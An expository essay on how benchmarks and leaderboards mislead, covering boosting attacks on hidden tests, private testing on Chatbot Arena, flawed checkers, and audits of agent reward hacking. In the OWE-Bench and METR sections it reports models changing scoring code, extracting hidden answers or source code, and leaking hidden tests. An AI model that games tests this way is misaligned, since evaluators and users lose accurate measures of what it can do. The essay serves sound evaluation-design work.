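Comparisons become misleading when they mix the two. The launch table in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* put Astra's 99.9 percent next to 7.8 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol, with a footnote about Astra's harness. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Sol's score came from the Standard harness, and admits that TNW had repeated the comparison without the caveat. Astra scored 62.7 percent on the Standard harness, which is still a large improvement. OpenAI's table also reports each model's best score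 at any reasoning effort. This made little difference to Astra's result, because all six of its Provider Adapter scores were above 96 percent, but on a noisier test it would favour whoever ran the most settings.

### How repeated submissions reveal a hidden test

Choosing the best of several results is more harmful when a team can use each score to design its next entry. Many machine-learning contests publish the test questions but hide the answers. Teams submit a list of answers, and the leaderboard shows what share is correct. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes how a team could exploit these scores without solving any of the questions.

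Suppose the leaderboard uses 4,000 hidden yes-or-no answers. The team submits 1,000 random lists of answers and keeps those that score above 50 percent, which typically beat chance by about 0.6 percentage points. For each question, the team then takes the answer that most of the kept lists gave. The small advantages add up, and a standard approximation puts the combined list at about 61 percent correct. On other questions, it would still get only half right.

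When teams use their scores to adjust later submissions, the error in those scores grows in proportion to √(*k*/*n*), where *k* is the number of submissions and *n* is the number of hidden answers. Kaggle, which hosts such contests, limits how often teams can submit and uses a second set of hidden answers for the final ranking. The second set protects that ranking, but the public scores can still be inflated during the contest.

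Blum and Hardt's method, the Ladder, reveals less. The leaderboard shows a team's new score only if it beats the team's previous best by more than a set margin. Otherwise it shows the previous best again, so the team learns only that it has not clearly improved. Random lists soon stop setting new records, because each record is harder to beat than the last, and the team is left with very few lists to combine.

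One version sets the margin automatically at *s*/√*n*, where *n* is the number of questions and *s* is the standard deviation of the difference between the two submissions' errors on each question. Suppose two submissions each answer 4,000 questions, and on 400 of them one is right and the other is wrong. Then *s* is about 0.32 and the margin is about half a percentage point, so the new submission would have to get at least 20 more questions right than the old one.

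Blum and Hardt proved that the Ladder's error grows at most in proportion to (log *k* / *n*)^(1/3), whatever the team does with the feedback. Going from a thousand submissions to a million multiplies √*k* by 32 but the cube root of log *k* by only 1.26. They also replayed 1,785 submissions from a Kaggle contest on predicting photo quality. The Ladder changed the order of two entries in the final top ten and three in the public top ten, and the differences were not statistically significant. It therefore did little harm in an honest contest, although there was little overfitting for it to prevent.

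One drawback is that a team making small but real improvements sees no change in its score. The method also depends on knowing who is submitting. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) shows that if one entrant holds *M* accounts, the number of hidden answers needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to *M*. Even honest teams can interpret a submission limit differently. An entrant in the TIGER contest asked whether two submissions a week meant two per team or two per member (zq1992, 2022, *About the submission limits*). The organisers answered that it was two per team, whereas a limit of two per member would have given a team of five ten submissions a week.

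### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

Fresh test questions do not remove the advantage of repeated attempts. On Chatbot Arena, visitors type a question, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. A statistical model turns the votes into scores. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined data from about two million of these comparisons and found that some companies had tested many versions of a model under false names and published only the result of the version they released. Meta had 27 private versions on the site shortly before it released Llama 4, and Google had ten.

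The researchers submitted two identical copies of one of their own models to measure how much luck could affect a score. One copy scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. They then submitted two different versions of a larger model, which scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them.

LMArena, which runs the site, disputed much of this in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. It said that any company could test as many versions as the site had room for, under a policy public since March 2024. It also pointed out that the error ranges of the two identical copies overlapped, so the gap between their scores was ordinary noise. That is true, but it doesn't answer the objection, because a company that can choose between noisy scores will choose the higher one.

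The size of the effect is less certain. Singh and colleagues simulated the gain, but their paper reports about 50 points from testing 20 versions in one place and about 100 points from testing ten in another. LMArena objected that the result depends on how much the researchers assumed the versions would vary, and put the real effect at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. A rough calculation gives a figure closer to LMArena's. The identical copies had error ranges of about 21 points either way. If these are 95 percent ranges, the best of 27 identical copies would score about 20 points too high on average, and less with more votes. A model with an 11-point lead wins only about 51.6 percent of votes, but with four models within a 17-point range, 11 points could still move a model up a few places.

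Picking the best-scoring version partly selects for real quality, not only luck. LMArena argues that its site helps companies find their best model, which is good for users. This is a fair defence of private testing, but not of hiding the other scores. Both sides had an interest in the outcome. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, and LMArena was defending its own product.

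Teams that test more versions also receive more data. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of the site's data. When they replaced 70 percent of a model's training examples with data from the site, its win rate on a related test, ArenaHard, rose from 23.5 to 49.9 percent. LMArena replied that ArenaHard is a fixed set of 500 questions judged by a language model, so the result may not carry over to human votes.

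The dispute led LMArena to announce a rule change. Previously, it published a model's score once the model had 2,000 votes, including votes from private testing. Under the new plan, if a company had tested more than ten models in parallel, LMArena would mark the released model's score as provisional until it had 2,000 more votes. The new votes help because the company did not use them to choose the model. But if old and new votes count equally, a model whose score was inflated by 11 points after 3,000 votes would still be inflated by about 6.6 points after 2,000 more. Discarding the old votes would remove the bias completely but make the score less precise at first. A company could also avoid the provisional label by testing exactly ten models.

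Singh and colleagues proposed a stricter rule that would let each company test perhaps three versions at a time and require LMArena to publish every score permanently. Readers could then see how many attempts a result took. Companies might test fewer experimental models, since a poor score would remain public.

Meta submitted a version of Llama 4 to LMArena that was customised to appeal to human voters, but released a different version to the public. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2025), LMArena said that Meta's interpretation of LMArena's policy "did not match what we expect from model providers", and that it was updating the policy. It did not accuse Meta of breaking a specific rule.

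Readers usually can't find out how many versions of a model a company tried. In *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, Yang and Chen (2026) calculate how many it could have tried before its published lead stopped being statistically significant. The number depends on how similar the versions are, because near-copies tend to succeed and fail on the same questions and so provide fewer chances of a lucky high score. In their examples, 27 related versions had the same effect as between five and 19 independent ones. On the Open LLM Leaderboard, which used fixed questions, the third-ranked model's lead over the next one would no longer be significant if its maker had tried just three versions. But for 391 of the 394 neighbouring pairs they examined, the lead was too small to be significant even without any selection among versions.

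### Counting disengagements in California

Reporting rules can distort comparisons in the same way even without a leaderboard. For years, companies that tested self-driving cars in California had to report disengagements, which occur when a car leaves autonomous mode. Journalists and companies often used miles per disengagement as a measure of quality. According to the California Department of Motor Vehicles, the rule covered any deactivation, including precautionary and routine ones.

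Suppose two companies use identical software, and each drives 10,000 miles in which the software fails twice. One tells its drivers to take over only when they must, which adds three disengagements to the two caused by failures. The other tells its drivers to take over whenever they feel unsure, which adds 48. The first company reports 2,000 miles per disengagement and the second reports 200. A company could also improve its figure by choosing easier roads, but telling drivers to wait longer before taking over is more worrying because it makes the tests more dangerous.

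The state replaced this requirement in regulations it adopted on 28 April 2026 and announced in the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). For cars with a test driver, a company now reports a takeover only if the driver was responding to a system failure, meaning a fault that keeps the system from driving reliably. The DMV argued that the old rule had produced too many reports of routine events unrelated to safety. According to the legal blog Inside Global Tech, the duty to report failures also varies with the type of permit and whether the vehicle needs a driver.

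Under the new rule, both companies in the example would report two failures, and cautious drivers would no longer make a company look worse. But each company has to decide whether a takeover was a response to a failure. If a driver brakes because the car seems about to misjudge a gap, nobody will know whether it would have. The new count therefore depends heavily on how strictly each company interprets "failure", whereas the old one needed little judgement, though it included too much.

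### Precise bans and the spirit of a contest

CARLA's driving leaderboard has rules of both kinds. Each team may currently make up to 20 submissions a month. CARLA's *Terms and conditions* (2020) bans entries from using privileged information from the simulator, such as exact world coordinates. Under those terms, the organisers reject entries that break this rule and ban the teams. The terms also let the organisers disqualify a team for any behaviour that could be "perceived as dishonest". The leaderboard's main page adds that actions which "deviate from the spirit of the CARLA leaderboard" could end a team's participation.

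The submission limit and the ban on privileged information are easy to follow. A team knows in advance whether it is complying, and the organisers can check by counting submissions and inspecting the code. But such rules cover only what the organisers thought of, so a team whose car parked early to protect its score broke neither of them.

The broader clauses could have covered parking, since the organisers said it went against the spirit of the leaderboard. They responded by changing the scoring formula, and their announcement mentions no penalties. This was probably fairer, because the organisers would have had to guess which cars had stopped on purpose in order to punish parking. A new formula also applies equally to everyone from a known date.

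A clause about the spirit of a contest is more useful against conduct that no team could honestly think acceptable, such as an entry that secretly contains the answers. But organisers may apply it more readily to a small team than to a famous company. ARC Prize tries to limit this risk with a fixed procedure. If it suspects manipulation, it investigates, has its board consult an outside academic panel, and publishes the outcome. Penalties range from removing a result to permanent exclusion.

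Precise rules also need consistent enforcement. The same ARC Prize policy caps the cost of a semi-private test run at $10,000, but the foundation reported costs of about $17,000 to almost $50,000 for GPT-6 Astra. Applying a cap to only some entrants favours systems that need more computing time, so organisers who make an exception should raise the limit for everyone or publish the expensive runs separately.

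## Testing the evaluation and judging a suspicious score

Rules for entrants can't fix an evaluation that gives credit for the wrong things. Designers can find many of these errors before release by running agents whose correct results they already know. Nobody knows the correct results for real entries in advance, so evaluators have to look for scores that are hard to explain and check what those systems did.

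### Agents that should fail

The simplest test agent does nothing. In *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) ran one on τ-bench, where an agent handles customer-service requests by looking up records, changing a database and replying to the customer. The do-nothing agent passed 38 percent of the airline tasks, while an agent built on GPT-4o had passed 35 percent.

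Some customers in τ-bench ask for things the airline doesn't allow, such as a refund on a non-refundable ticket. A competent agent looks up the ticket, applies the rules and refuses. But the checker only compares the final database with the correct one and, in some tasks, searches the reply for required text. If the database should stay the same and the task requires no text, an agent that stops immediately also passes.

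This makes published scores harder to interpret. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) tested 14 models on 50 airline tasks. Claude Opus 4.1 passed 54 percent, GPT-5 30 percent and DeepSeek R1 10 percent. If doing nothing passes 19 of the same 50 tasks, at least eight of Claude's 27 successes required it to do something, but possibly none of GPT-5's 15 did. GPT-5 must have failed at least four tasks that it could have passed by doing nothing, presumably because it made changes it shouldn't have.

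According to *When Should an Agent Refresh?* (2026), the March 2026 release of τ-bench's successor still uses the same two checks for airline tasks, so an agent that does nothing would still pass any task that requires neither a change nor a particular reply.

Other flaws need other test agents.

| Test agent | Expected result | What a different result suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Does nothing | Fails | The task starts out solved, or the checker accepts an unchanged state |
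| Acts at random | Scores no better than chance | The answer is too easy to hit by luck |
| Lists every possible answer | Fails | The checker finds the right answer and ignores the rest |
| Receives no instruction | Fails most tasks | The scene gives the task away |
| Follows a correct solution but gets one step wrong | Fails | The checker is missing a condition |
| Solves the task in an unusual but valid way | Passes | The checker enforces an unstated requirement |

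On τ-bench, an agent that replied with all the data it could find passed 40 percent of the airline tasks and 9.6 percent of the retail tasks. On *CFAgentBench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that handle construction finance, an agent that did nothing passed none of the 40 tasks. The known solutions succeeded in all five runs when replayed.

An empty submission can reveal faults in the harness as well. *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (2026) describes an agent that read a chapter it was supposed to summarise and then stopped, without trying to exploit anything. The harness marked the empty submission as invalid but still gave it a perfect score.

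Testing an evaluation with a random agent takes repeated runs. *CogArena* (2026), which puts agents through behavioural experiments, used a script that pressed a random valid key on every trial. The script passed four of the benchmark's statistical tests too easily, so the designers tightened two, replaced one and dropped one. They then ran the script ten times on each task, and it passed each remaining test in fewer than half of the sessions. Ten runs give only a rough estimate. A random agent that fails all ten could still have a true success rate as high as 26 percent, because an agent with that rate would fail ten times in a row about 5 percent of the time (0.74^10 ≈ 0.05).

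Designers can test whether the instruction matters by running a capable policy with the instruction left blank. If a scene allows four equally likely tasks, the policy should succeed about a quarter of the time at most. A higher rate means that something else reveals the task. The small LIBERO network exposed this weakness in a similar way.

Near misses, which are attempts with a single error, test whether the checker enforces each of its conditions. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) replayed one successful τ-bench attempt with one database change made incorrectly, and another with the wrong answer in the reply. The scorer gave both zero. The same scorer passed an agent that did nothing on five of 115 retail tasks, so a checker can catch wrong actions and still reward inaction.

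### Solutions that should pass

A checker that rejected everything would look perfect if designers tested it only on agents that should fail. They therefore also need to test it on solutions that should pass, and SimAudit showed with robot benchmarks that one expert solution isn't enough. Zhu and colleagues give an example from BIRD, a benchmark for writing database queries. One task asks for details of the country with the smallest population. If two countries tie for smallest, one correct query returns both and another returns only one. The benchmark compares each result with that of its own query, so it can reject a correct query.

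Faulty tests are common. *Veritas* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) reports that 93 software developers reviewed 1,699 tasks from SWE-bench. They flagged 61.1 percent for tests that might reject valid solutions, and discarded 68.3 percent overall. The 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified came from the rest, but a year later researchers found 26 among them whose tests accepted wrong fixes.

Zhang and colleagues needed reliable verdicts for their research on generating checkers automatically, so they first tested the benchmarks' official checkers. Depending on the benchmark, a checker had to accept the known solution, reject some other attempts and give the same verdicts in three runs. For software repairs, they tested each checker on the correct change, an empty change, and the correct change with one of its added lines removed. The shortened change could still work if the removed line was unimportant,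 so a person examined every verdict that differed from the expected one.

They also deleted one of the checker's conditions to see whether any verdict changed. If none does, the set of test attempts is too weak. For example, suppose a designer deletes the condition that a bottle must be shaken, and no verdict changes. Then no attempt failed only because the robot didn't shake the bottle, so the attempts can't show whether that condition works.

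Repeated runs matter most when a language model is the judge. *Beyond Leaderboards* (Grynets, Koziuberda and colleagues, 2026) found that a model judging converted database code changed its verdict on 16.2 percent of repeated items, even at the setting that minimises randomness. The team also runs a do-nothing agent before letting any system optimise against a metric, since optimisation would amplify whatever the metric wrongly rewards.

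### The Agentic Benchmark Checklist

Zhu and colleagues combined such tests with other good practices in the Agentic Benchmark Checklist, which is built around two conditions. Task validity means that an agent can complete the task if and only if it has the ability the benchmark is meant to measure. Outcome validity means that the checker returns success if and only if the agent completed the task. The checklist also covers reporting, which should include the scores of trivial agents.

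The researchers applied it to ten benchmarks. Seven had flaws in task validity, seven had flaws in outcome validity, and all ten had gaps in reporting. The table shows some of the effects they measured, along with those from CVE-Bench, a website-attack benchmark they were repairing.

| Benchmark | Flaw | Effect on the score |
|---|---|---|
| KernelBench | Tests varied the numbers in the input but not its shape or memory layout | 31 points too high |
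| CVE-Bench | The checker looked for a command in a log, even if the command never ran | 32.5 points too high |
| WebArena | The checker ignored extra text, and nobody had tested the model judge's accuracy | 1.4 to 5.2 percent too high |
| SWE-Lancer | An agent could replace the tests with one that always passes | 100 percent without solving a task |
| OSWorld, browser tasks | Changes to websites broke 13 of 46 tasks | 28 points too low |

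These figures measure different things. The KernelBench figure comes from retesting programs that an AI system had already written, so it shows how much an actual score was inflated. The SWE-Lancer figure shows only what an agent could have scored. The OSWorld figure equals the share of broken tasks, which implies that the agent would otherwise have completed all of them.

The checklist also includes looking for odd results in pilot runs. If agents keep failing easy tasks, the tasks may be impossible, and if they succeed only on hard ones, there may be a shortcut. In CVE-Bench, agents consistently passed a task that required making a website contact a forbidden server, because they could contact the server themselves. After the researchers blocked this, success rates fell by 10 points.

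A checklist can miss flaws when people answer it incorrectly. Zhu and colleagues recorded that OSWorld kept agents away from the correct answers and had no vulnerabilities in its implementation, but BenchJack later achieved a near-perfect score on it without doing the tasks. Later designers have added ongoing checks. *Automating ML for Science* (2026), a benchmark that follows the checklist, uses a separate agent to read every attempt for signs of gaming, and its designers compared the agent's judgements with human ones.

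### Faster robot policies that seemed to improve

After an evaluation is released, a result deserves a closer look if nothing in the method explains the gain. Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Faster and Better?*, noticed such gains in research on speeding up robot policies. They compared π0.5, a model that turns camera images and an instruction into movements, with three faster versions. Two use a method called DP-Cache, which reuses earlier calculations. DP-Cache-Fast does a full calculation at every fifth step and runs 2.56 times as fast as π0.5, while DP-Cache-Slow does one at every second step and runs 1.62 times as fast. The third, ProbeFlow, skips some of the steps that refine each movement.

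All three only approximate the original policy, without further training, yet they had higher success rates than the original on some tasks. An approximation can improve a policy by accident, and if it were exactly as good as the original, chance would still put it ahead on about half of the tasks. A higher success rate was therefore worth investigating but was not evidence of a flaw.

Chen and colleagues first checked that both policies had received the same instruction, scene and settings. They then examined attempts in which one policy passed and the other failed. Recording video would have lengthened an attempt from about 86 to 160 seconds, so they plotted the logged paths of the object and the gripper instead. They added the checker's acceptance region (the area an object must enter to count as a success) to the same plot, and marked when success was recorded and whether the gripper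 was open. They compared the plots with the instruction and the training demonstrations, read the relevant code, and watched videos only where something looked wrong. If they found a flaw, they searched for it in other tasks that used the same code.

Two tasks from RoboTwin show how a flaw can favour the faster policy.

| Task | Policy | Original success rate (%) | Revised success rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
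| Place Shoe | Original policy | 65 | 74 |
| Place Shoe | DP-Cache-Fast | 68 | 69 |
| Put Bottles Dustbin | Original policy | 24 | 24 |
| Put Bottles Dustbin | DP-Cache-Slow | 28 | 22 |

The instruction in "Place Shoe" is to put a shoe on a mat, but the checker also required the toe to point left, as it did in the demonstrations. In one pair of attempts from the same starting position, the original policy put the shoe on the mat pointing right, a silent failure, while DP-Cache-Fast put it down pointing left and passed. Once the checker accepted both directions, the original policy gained nine points and DP-Cache-Fast gained one, so the original policy went from three points behind to five points ahead.

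The designers could instead have added the direction to the instruction, and the original policy might then have followed it. Choosing between these repairs means deciding what the intended task is. Chen and colleagues changed the instruction for a task in which robots arrange blocks by size.

In "Put Bottles Dustbin", the robot must pick up bottles and drop them into a bin. The plot for one attempt by DP-Cache-Slow showed a bottle reaching the acceptance region without the gripper carrying it there. The robot had knocked the bottle off the table, and it had rolled in. The checker tested only where the bottle ended up, so it recorded a phantom success.

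The revised checker also requires the gripper to have been directly above the region at some point in the 250 milliseconds before the bottle enters it. Chen and colleagues chose this interval by timing bottles dropped from up to 30 cm above table height. It matches the calculated time for a 30 cm fall, √(2 × 0.3 / 9.8) ≈ 0.25 seconds. The original policy lost no successes, but DP-Cache-Slow lost six points and fell behind the original. The new condition is still a proxy, because a gripper that happened to be above the bin when a bottle rolled in would satisfy it.

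Neither revised result proves that the original policy is better. With 100 attempts per policy, chance could easily produce a five-point gap between two independent sets of attempts. The plots are stronger evidence because they show valid placements that failed and invalid ones that passed.

### Twenty-two bugs and four design limitations

Chen and colleagues extended the audit to seven robot benchmarks and found 22 bugs. In nine, the task differed among the instruction, the checker and the demonstrations. Six gave the robot the wrong instruction or an unsuitable starting scene. The other seven made it hard to repeat a test under the same conditions.

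In one LIBERO-PRO task, the instruction was to turn a stove on, but the checker required the stove to be off. Correcting the instructions in the group of tasks that included such conflicts raised the original policy's success rate from 0.4 to 53.2 percent. Chen and colleagues note that this moved the policy from last place to first, but all four policies were within one percentage point of each other before and after the repair, so the change in order isn't what made the bug important. It mattered because it hid an ability that all four policies had.

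In a RoboCasa task about moving drinkware between counters, both counters could be the same object, in which case the task was complete before the robot moved. Removing these cases reduced the original policy's success rate from 20 percent to zero. Running a do-nothing agent before release would have exposed this bug.

Bugs that affect repeatability are harder to see. Simulators use a number called a seed to reproduce random choices, but in RoboTwin the same seed could give two policies different instructions for the same scene. In LIBERO, different versions of the physics engine drew the scene differently, and changing the version raised success on one task from 62 to 88 percent.

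The four design limitations came from how the checkers defined success, not from coding errors. The checkers tested where an object ended up but not how it got there, and they used arbitrary distance limits. In a scanning task, ProbeFlow scored 36 percent and the original policy 31 percent when the limit was 25 mm, but at 50 mm ProbeFlow scored 50 percent and the original policy 58 percent. A reader who sees results for only one limit can't tell that the ranking depends on it.

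The simulators also gave objects unrealistic masses. A fan in RoboTwin weighed 10 grams, so a robot could lift it by the edge. When Chen and colleagues raised its mass to 600 grams, DP-Cache-Fast fell from 61 to 33 percent, while the original policy fell only from 40 to 38. The policies had trained with the light fan, so the comparison may have been unfair, but the original policy still led by 53 to 45 percent after further training with the heavier one.

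The last limitation was that simulated robots smoothed out jerky commands more than a real robot did. Chen and colleagues responded with a score that gives full credit for a success only to the policy with the smoothest commands, and as little as 40 percent to the jerkiest. ProbeFlow's score on the scanning task fell from 36 percent to 14.4 percent. Unlike the bug fixes, this changes what the benchmark measures. Smooth movement may matter on a real robot, but the score now combines it with task completion.

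An audit that starts from surprising gains can also mislead. If researchers look for errors only where the faster policy wins, their repairs will tend to favour the original policy. Chen and colleagues reduced this risk by also checking related tasks without suspicious gains, and the faster policies kept some of their leads. On one group of LIBERO-PRO tasks, DP-Cache-Fast succeeded in 22.2 percent of attempts after the repair, against 20.0 percent for the original policy. Reviewers could reduce the risk further by judging attempts without knowing which policy made them.

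### Counting deliberate exploits

Robot policies usually benefit from such flaws by accident. With software agents, evaluators also need to know how often an agent looked for them. In *OWE-Bench*, Cole, Dimakis and colleagues (2026) counted how often agents did so across 26 long engineering tasks, such as designing an aircraft or speeding up a database. Each of 14 models tried every task eight times, for a total of 2,912 runs.

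They defined reward hacking as pursuing the score without doing the intended engineering work. This included changing the evaluation's software, recovering hidden answers and exploiting gaps between the task and its checks. They counted an exploit only if the agent acted this way and its commands made the purpose clear, for example when it tried one seed after another to reconstruct hidden answers. Exploits still counted if they failed or if the agent later reversed them.

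An agent's written reasoning could support a finding of an exploit but was never required for one. Models reveal very different amounts of their reasoning, so a count based on stated intentions would make the more open models look worse. Language models read every attempt and flagged suspected exploits, which people then checked against the commands, the instructions and the scoring code. The human check guards against false accusations, but not against exploits that the language models missed.

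Cole and colleagues did not count the use of public methods and code, which the rules allowed. They separately recorded false claims of success, searches for the benchmark's solutions and ambiguous cases. Before release, they tested the defences by telling agents to maximise their scores without doing the work. They excluded those runs because the agents were following instructions.

Cole and colleagues found exploits in 38 attempts, or 1.3 percent. Ten of these were less clear-cut than the rest, because the agents returned stored copies of public example parts instead of writing a program that could interpret new drawings. Excluding those ten lowers the rate to 1.0 percent. Adding the 11 borderline cases that the team listed but did not count to the full 38 would raise the rate to about 1.7 percent, if each came from a different attempt. Gemini 4 Argon had the highest rate, at 5.3 percent,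 but seven of its 11 exploits were on a single task.

Changing the scoring software never raised a score, because the scorer ran separately with clean code. Eight exploits did earn some reward, and Cole and colleagues set those scores to zero. This lowered each model's average by at most 0.13 points and didn't change the rankings. Each model made 208 attempts, so cheating to get a perfect score on one of them could raise its average by no more than about half a point.

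Such an audit doesn't catch an agent that does the work but fits it too closely to the examples it can see. OWE-Bench measures this overfitting by scoring each submission separately on visible cases, which the agent could test against, and on hidden ones. Scores were 18 points lower on the hidden cases on average, and 35 points lower for Gemini 4 Argon. Scoring only the visible cases would have ranked Argon fifth instead of eighth. Gaming doesn't explain the whole gap, since some hidden cases deliberately tested new conditions. Excluding two tasks with such cases reduced the average gap to 12 points.

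### Scoring a run that cheated

Setting a few scores to zero made little difference in OWE-Bench, but how evaluators treat cheating can also determine the whole result. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is the time skilled people need for tasks that the model completes half the time. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, it detected a higher rate of cheating than for any other public model it had tested with the same harness. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In another, its intermediate submissions included code that revealed information about the hidden tests.

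METR calculated the time horizon in three ways.

| Treatment of cheating runs | Time horizon (hours) | 95 percent interval (hours) | What the treatment assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 | 5 to 40 | The model could not have done the task honestly |
| Discard | 71 | 13 to 11,400 | The remaining runs are representative |
| Count as successes | Over 270 | Not given | The model could have done the task honestly |

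Suppose a model attempts ten long tasks, completes three honestly, fails three and cheats on four. Its success rate is 30 percent if the cheating runs count as failures, 50 percent if the evaluator discards them and 70 percent if they count as successes. The effect can be much larger on the model's time horizon, the task length at which its success rate crosses 50 percent. If the success rate stays near 50 percent over a wide range of task lengths, a small change in that rate can greatly change the time horizon.

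METR considers none of the three figures a robust measurement. The two lower figures depend on how much cheating METR detected, because an undetected cheat counts as an honest success. Discarding the detected cases left no data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative. The highest figure is far above the range the tasks can measure reliably. According to The Decoder, only five of METR's 228 tasks are designed to take people 16 hours or more.

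METR also believes prompts and the exact wording of tasks can affect how often a model cheats. Different instructions could therefore change the 11.3-hour figure even if the model's ability stayed the same.

Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* explains that METR normally counts cheating runs as failures. This is the best rule for ranking models, because it gives them no credit for cheating. It also puts GPT-5.6 Sol below Claude Mythos Preview, which had a time horizon of at least 16 hours, whereas counting the runs as successes would put Sol far above. But the rule may underestimate what a model can do, because a model that took an easy exploit may also have been able to do the task. This matters more if the purpose is to judge whether the model is dangerous.

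METR instead based that judgement on benchmark scores supplied by OpenAI and the long-term trend in AI capabilities. It concluded that the model was probably not far beyond the best existing systems at software and research tasks. OpenAI had the right to review the post before publication, but METR says it did not change its conclusions as a result. Publishing all three figures was more informative than choosing one, because readers can see that the result depends mainly on how METR treated the cheating.

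## Closing loopholes without making the score unusable

A designer who notices false successes usually makes the checker stricter. This may close the loophole, but a stricter checker also tends to reject more attempts that completed the task. Whether the score improves depends on how common each error is and which entrants it affects.

### How checker errors change a ranking

Let *p* be the share of attempts in which a policy really does the task. Let *a* be the share of its failures that the checker accepts, and *b* the share of its successes that the checker rejects. The measured success rate is

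*p*(1 − *b*) + (1 − *p*)*a*.

The table applies this to two imaginary policies.

| Policy | True success rate (*p*) | Failures accepted (*a*) | Successes rejected (*b*) | Measured rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.50 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.485 |
| Second | 0.45 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.51 |

The worse policy ranks higher because more of its failures end in a state the checker accepts, such as a gripper that stops just above a bell. If the checker's false positive rate *a* and false negative rate *b* were the same for both policies, a policy with true success rate *p* would have a measured rate of *a* + *p*(1 − *a* − *b*). The better policy would then still rank higher as long as *a* + *b* was below 1, although the errors would shrink its lead.

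Suppose the designer then tightens the checker until it accepts no failures. The new version also rejects 5 percent of the second policy's successes and 20 percent of the first's, because the first policy places objects in an unusual but valid way. The first policy now scores 0.50 × 0.80 = 0.40 and the second scores 0.45 × 0.95 ≈ 0.43, so the ranking is still wrong.

The downside of strictness also grows as systems improve. Raising *b* by one percentage point lowers the score by 0.1 percentage points for a policy that succeeds 10 percent of the time, and by 0.9 points for one that succeeds 90 percent of the time. If *a* is zero, no policy can score above 1 − *b*.

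Designers can correct a score by having people review a sample of each policy's attempts to estimate the score's error rates for that policy. The true rate is the measured rate minus *a*, divided by 1 − *a* − *b*. For the second policy in the table, that gives (0.51 − 0.15) / 0.80 = 0.45.

### Tests that rejected correct software

False rejections became a serious problem on SWE-bench Verified, the 500-problem test of software repair. The best score had risen only from 74.9 to 80.9 percent in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the models or the benchmark caused the remaining failures. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and another team checked every flaw they flagged.

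The reviewers found serious faults in 59.4 percent of these problems. In 35.5 percent, the tests required a particular way of writing the solution. In one case, the tests imported a function named "get_annotation", which the problem description never mentioned, so a correct repair that used another name would fail. In another 18.8 percent, the tests checked for features the description didn't mention.

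The 59.4 percent figure doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI audited only 138 problems that o3 often failed. The flawed problems number 82, or 16.4 percent of the full 500. The audit provides little information about the other 362. Since o3 consistently passed them, their tests must accept at least some solutions, but they may also accept wrong ones.

Overly strict tests can also create a loophole by requiring details that the description omits, which gives an advantage to models that have seen the original repair. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter that the description didn't explicitly ask for, and the model recalled in its written reasoning roughly when the software's developers had added it. OpenAI also used GPT-5 to question models from three companies, and all of them reproduced the original repair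 or exact wording for some problems. OpenAI did not report how many problems were affected, so how much memory contributed to the scores is unknown.

OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* withdrew that recommendation later in 2026. An automatic filter had flagged 286 of the benchmark's 731 public tasks. Researchers working with software agents judged 200 of these to be broken, or 27.4 percent of the public set. Engineers, with five reviewing each task, judged 249 to be broken, or 34.1 percent. As before, some tests were too strict or checked unstated requirements. Others were too weak to catch incomplete work, and some task descriptions were misleading.

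OpenAI estimates that about 30 percent of the tasks in SWE-bench Pro's public set are broken. This could be too low, because the 445 tasks that passed the filter received no closer review. The estimate also can't be applied to the rest of SWE-bench Pro or to other coding benchmarks.

Models can pass some broken tasks. The best model passed 80.3 percent of the public set, or 587 tasks, but by the lower count only 531 tasks are sound, so it must have passed at least 56 broken ones. Weak tests were the main fault in only about 30 tasks by that count, so some of those passes came on tasks with other faults, where the model may have guessed what the tests required or already had the answer. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the ranking company Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions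 from the projects' histories.

Both benchmarks took their tests from real software projects, where developers had written many of the tests to check one particular change. These tests can reject other valid solutions, much as RoboDojo's checkers failed robots that had done the task.

### Why no metric is safe against every policy

Careful repairs can remove faults like these, but what they can achieve has a theoretical limit. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) compares a true reward with a proxy, the reward a system receives. It calls the proxy hackable if the two rewards rank at least one pair of policies in opposite orders. Otherwise, the proxy is unhackable, and raising it can never lower the true reward.

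One of the paper's examples is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 point to its owner. A proxy that counts only the attic gives a higher score to a robot that cleans just the attic than to one that cleans the other two rooms, though the owner would prefer the second robot. Adding the bedroom to the proxy prevents it from ever ranking two robots in the opposite order from the owner, provided a robot either cleans a room or doesn't.

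The proxy is no longer safe if the robot can act at random. Suppose one policy cleans the attic half the time and does nothing otherwise, while another always cleans the kitchen. The proxy scores the first policy higher (0.5 against 0), even though its true value is lower (0.5 against 1).

Skalse and colleagues prove that this happens in general. Over all policies, including random ones, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks every policy exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards gives every policy the same value. A policy's expected reward is a weighted sum of how often it takes each action in each situation. When those frequencies can vary freely, two rewards with different weights will rank some pair of policies differently. The problem remains even among policies that are close to the best, or that act almost predictably, because their frequencies can still vary slightly.

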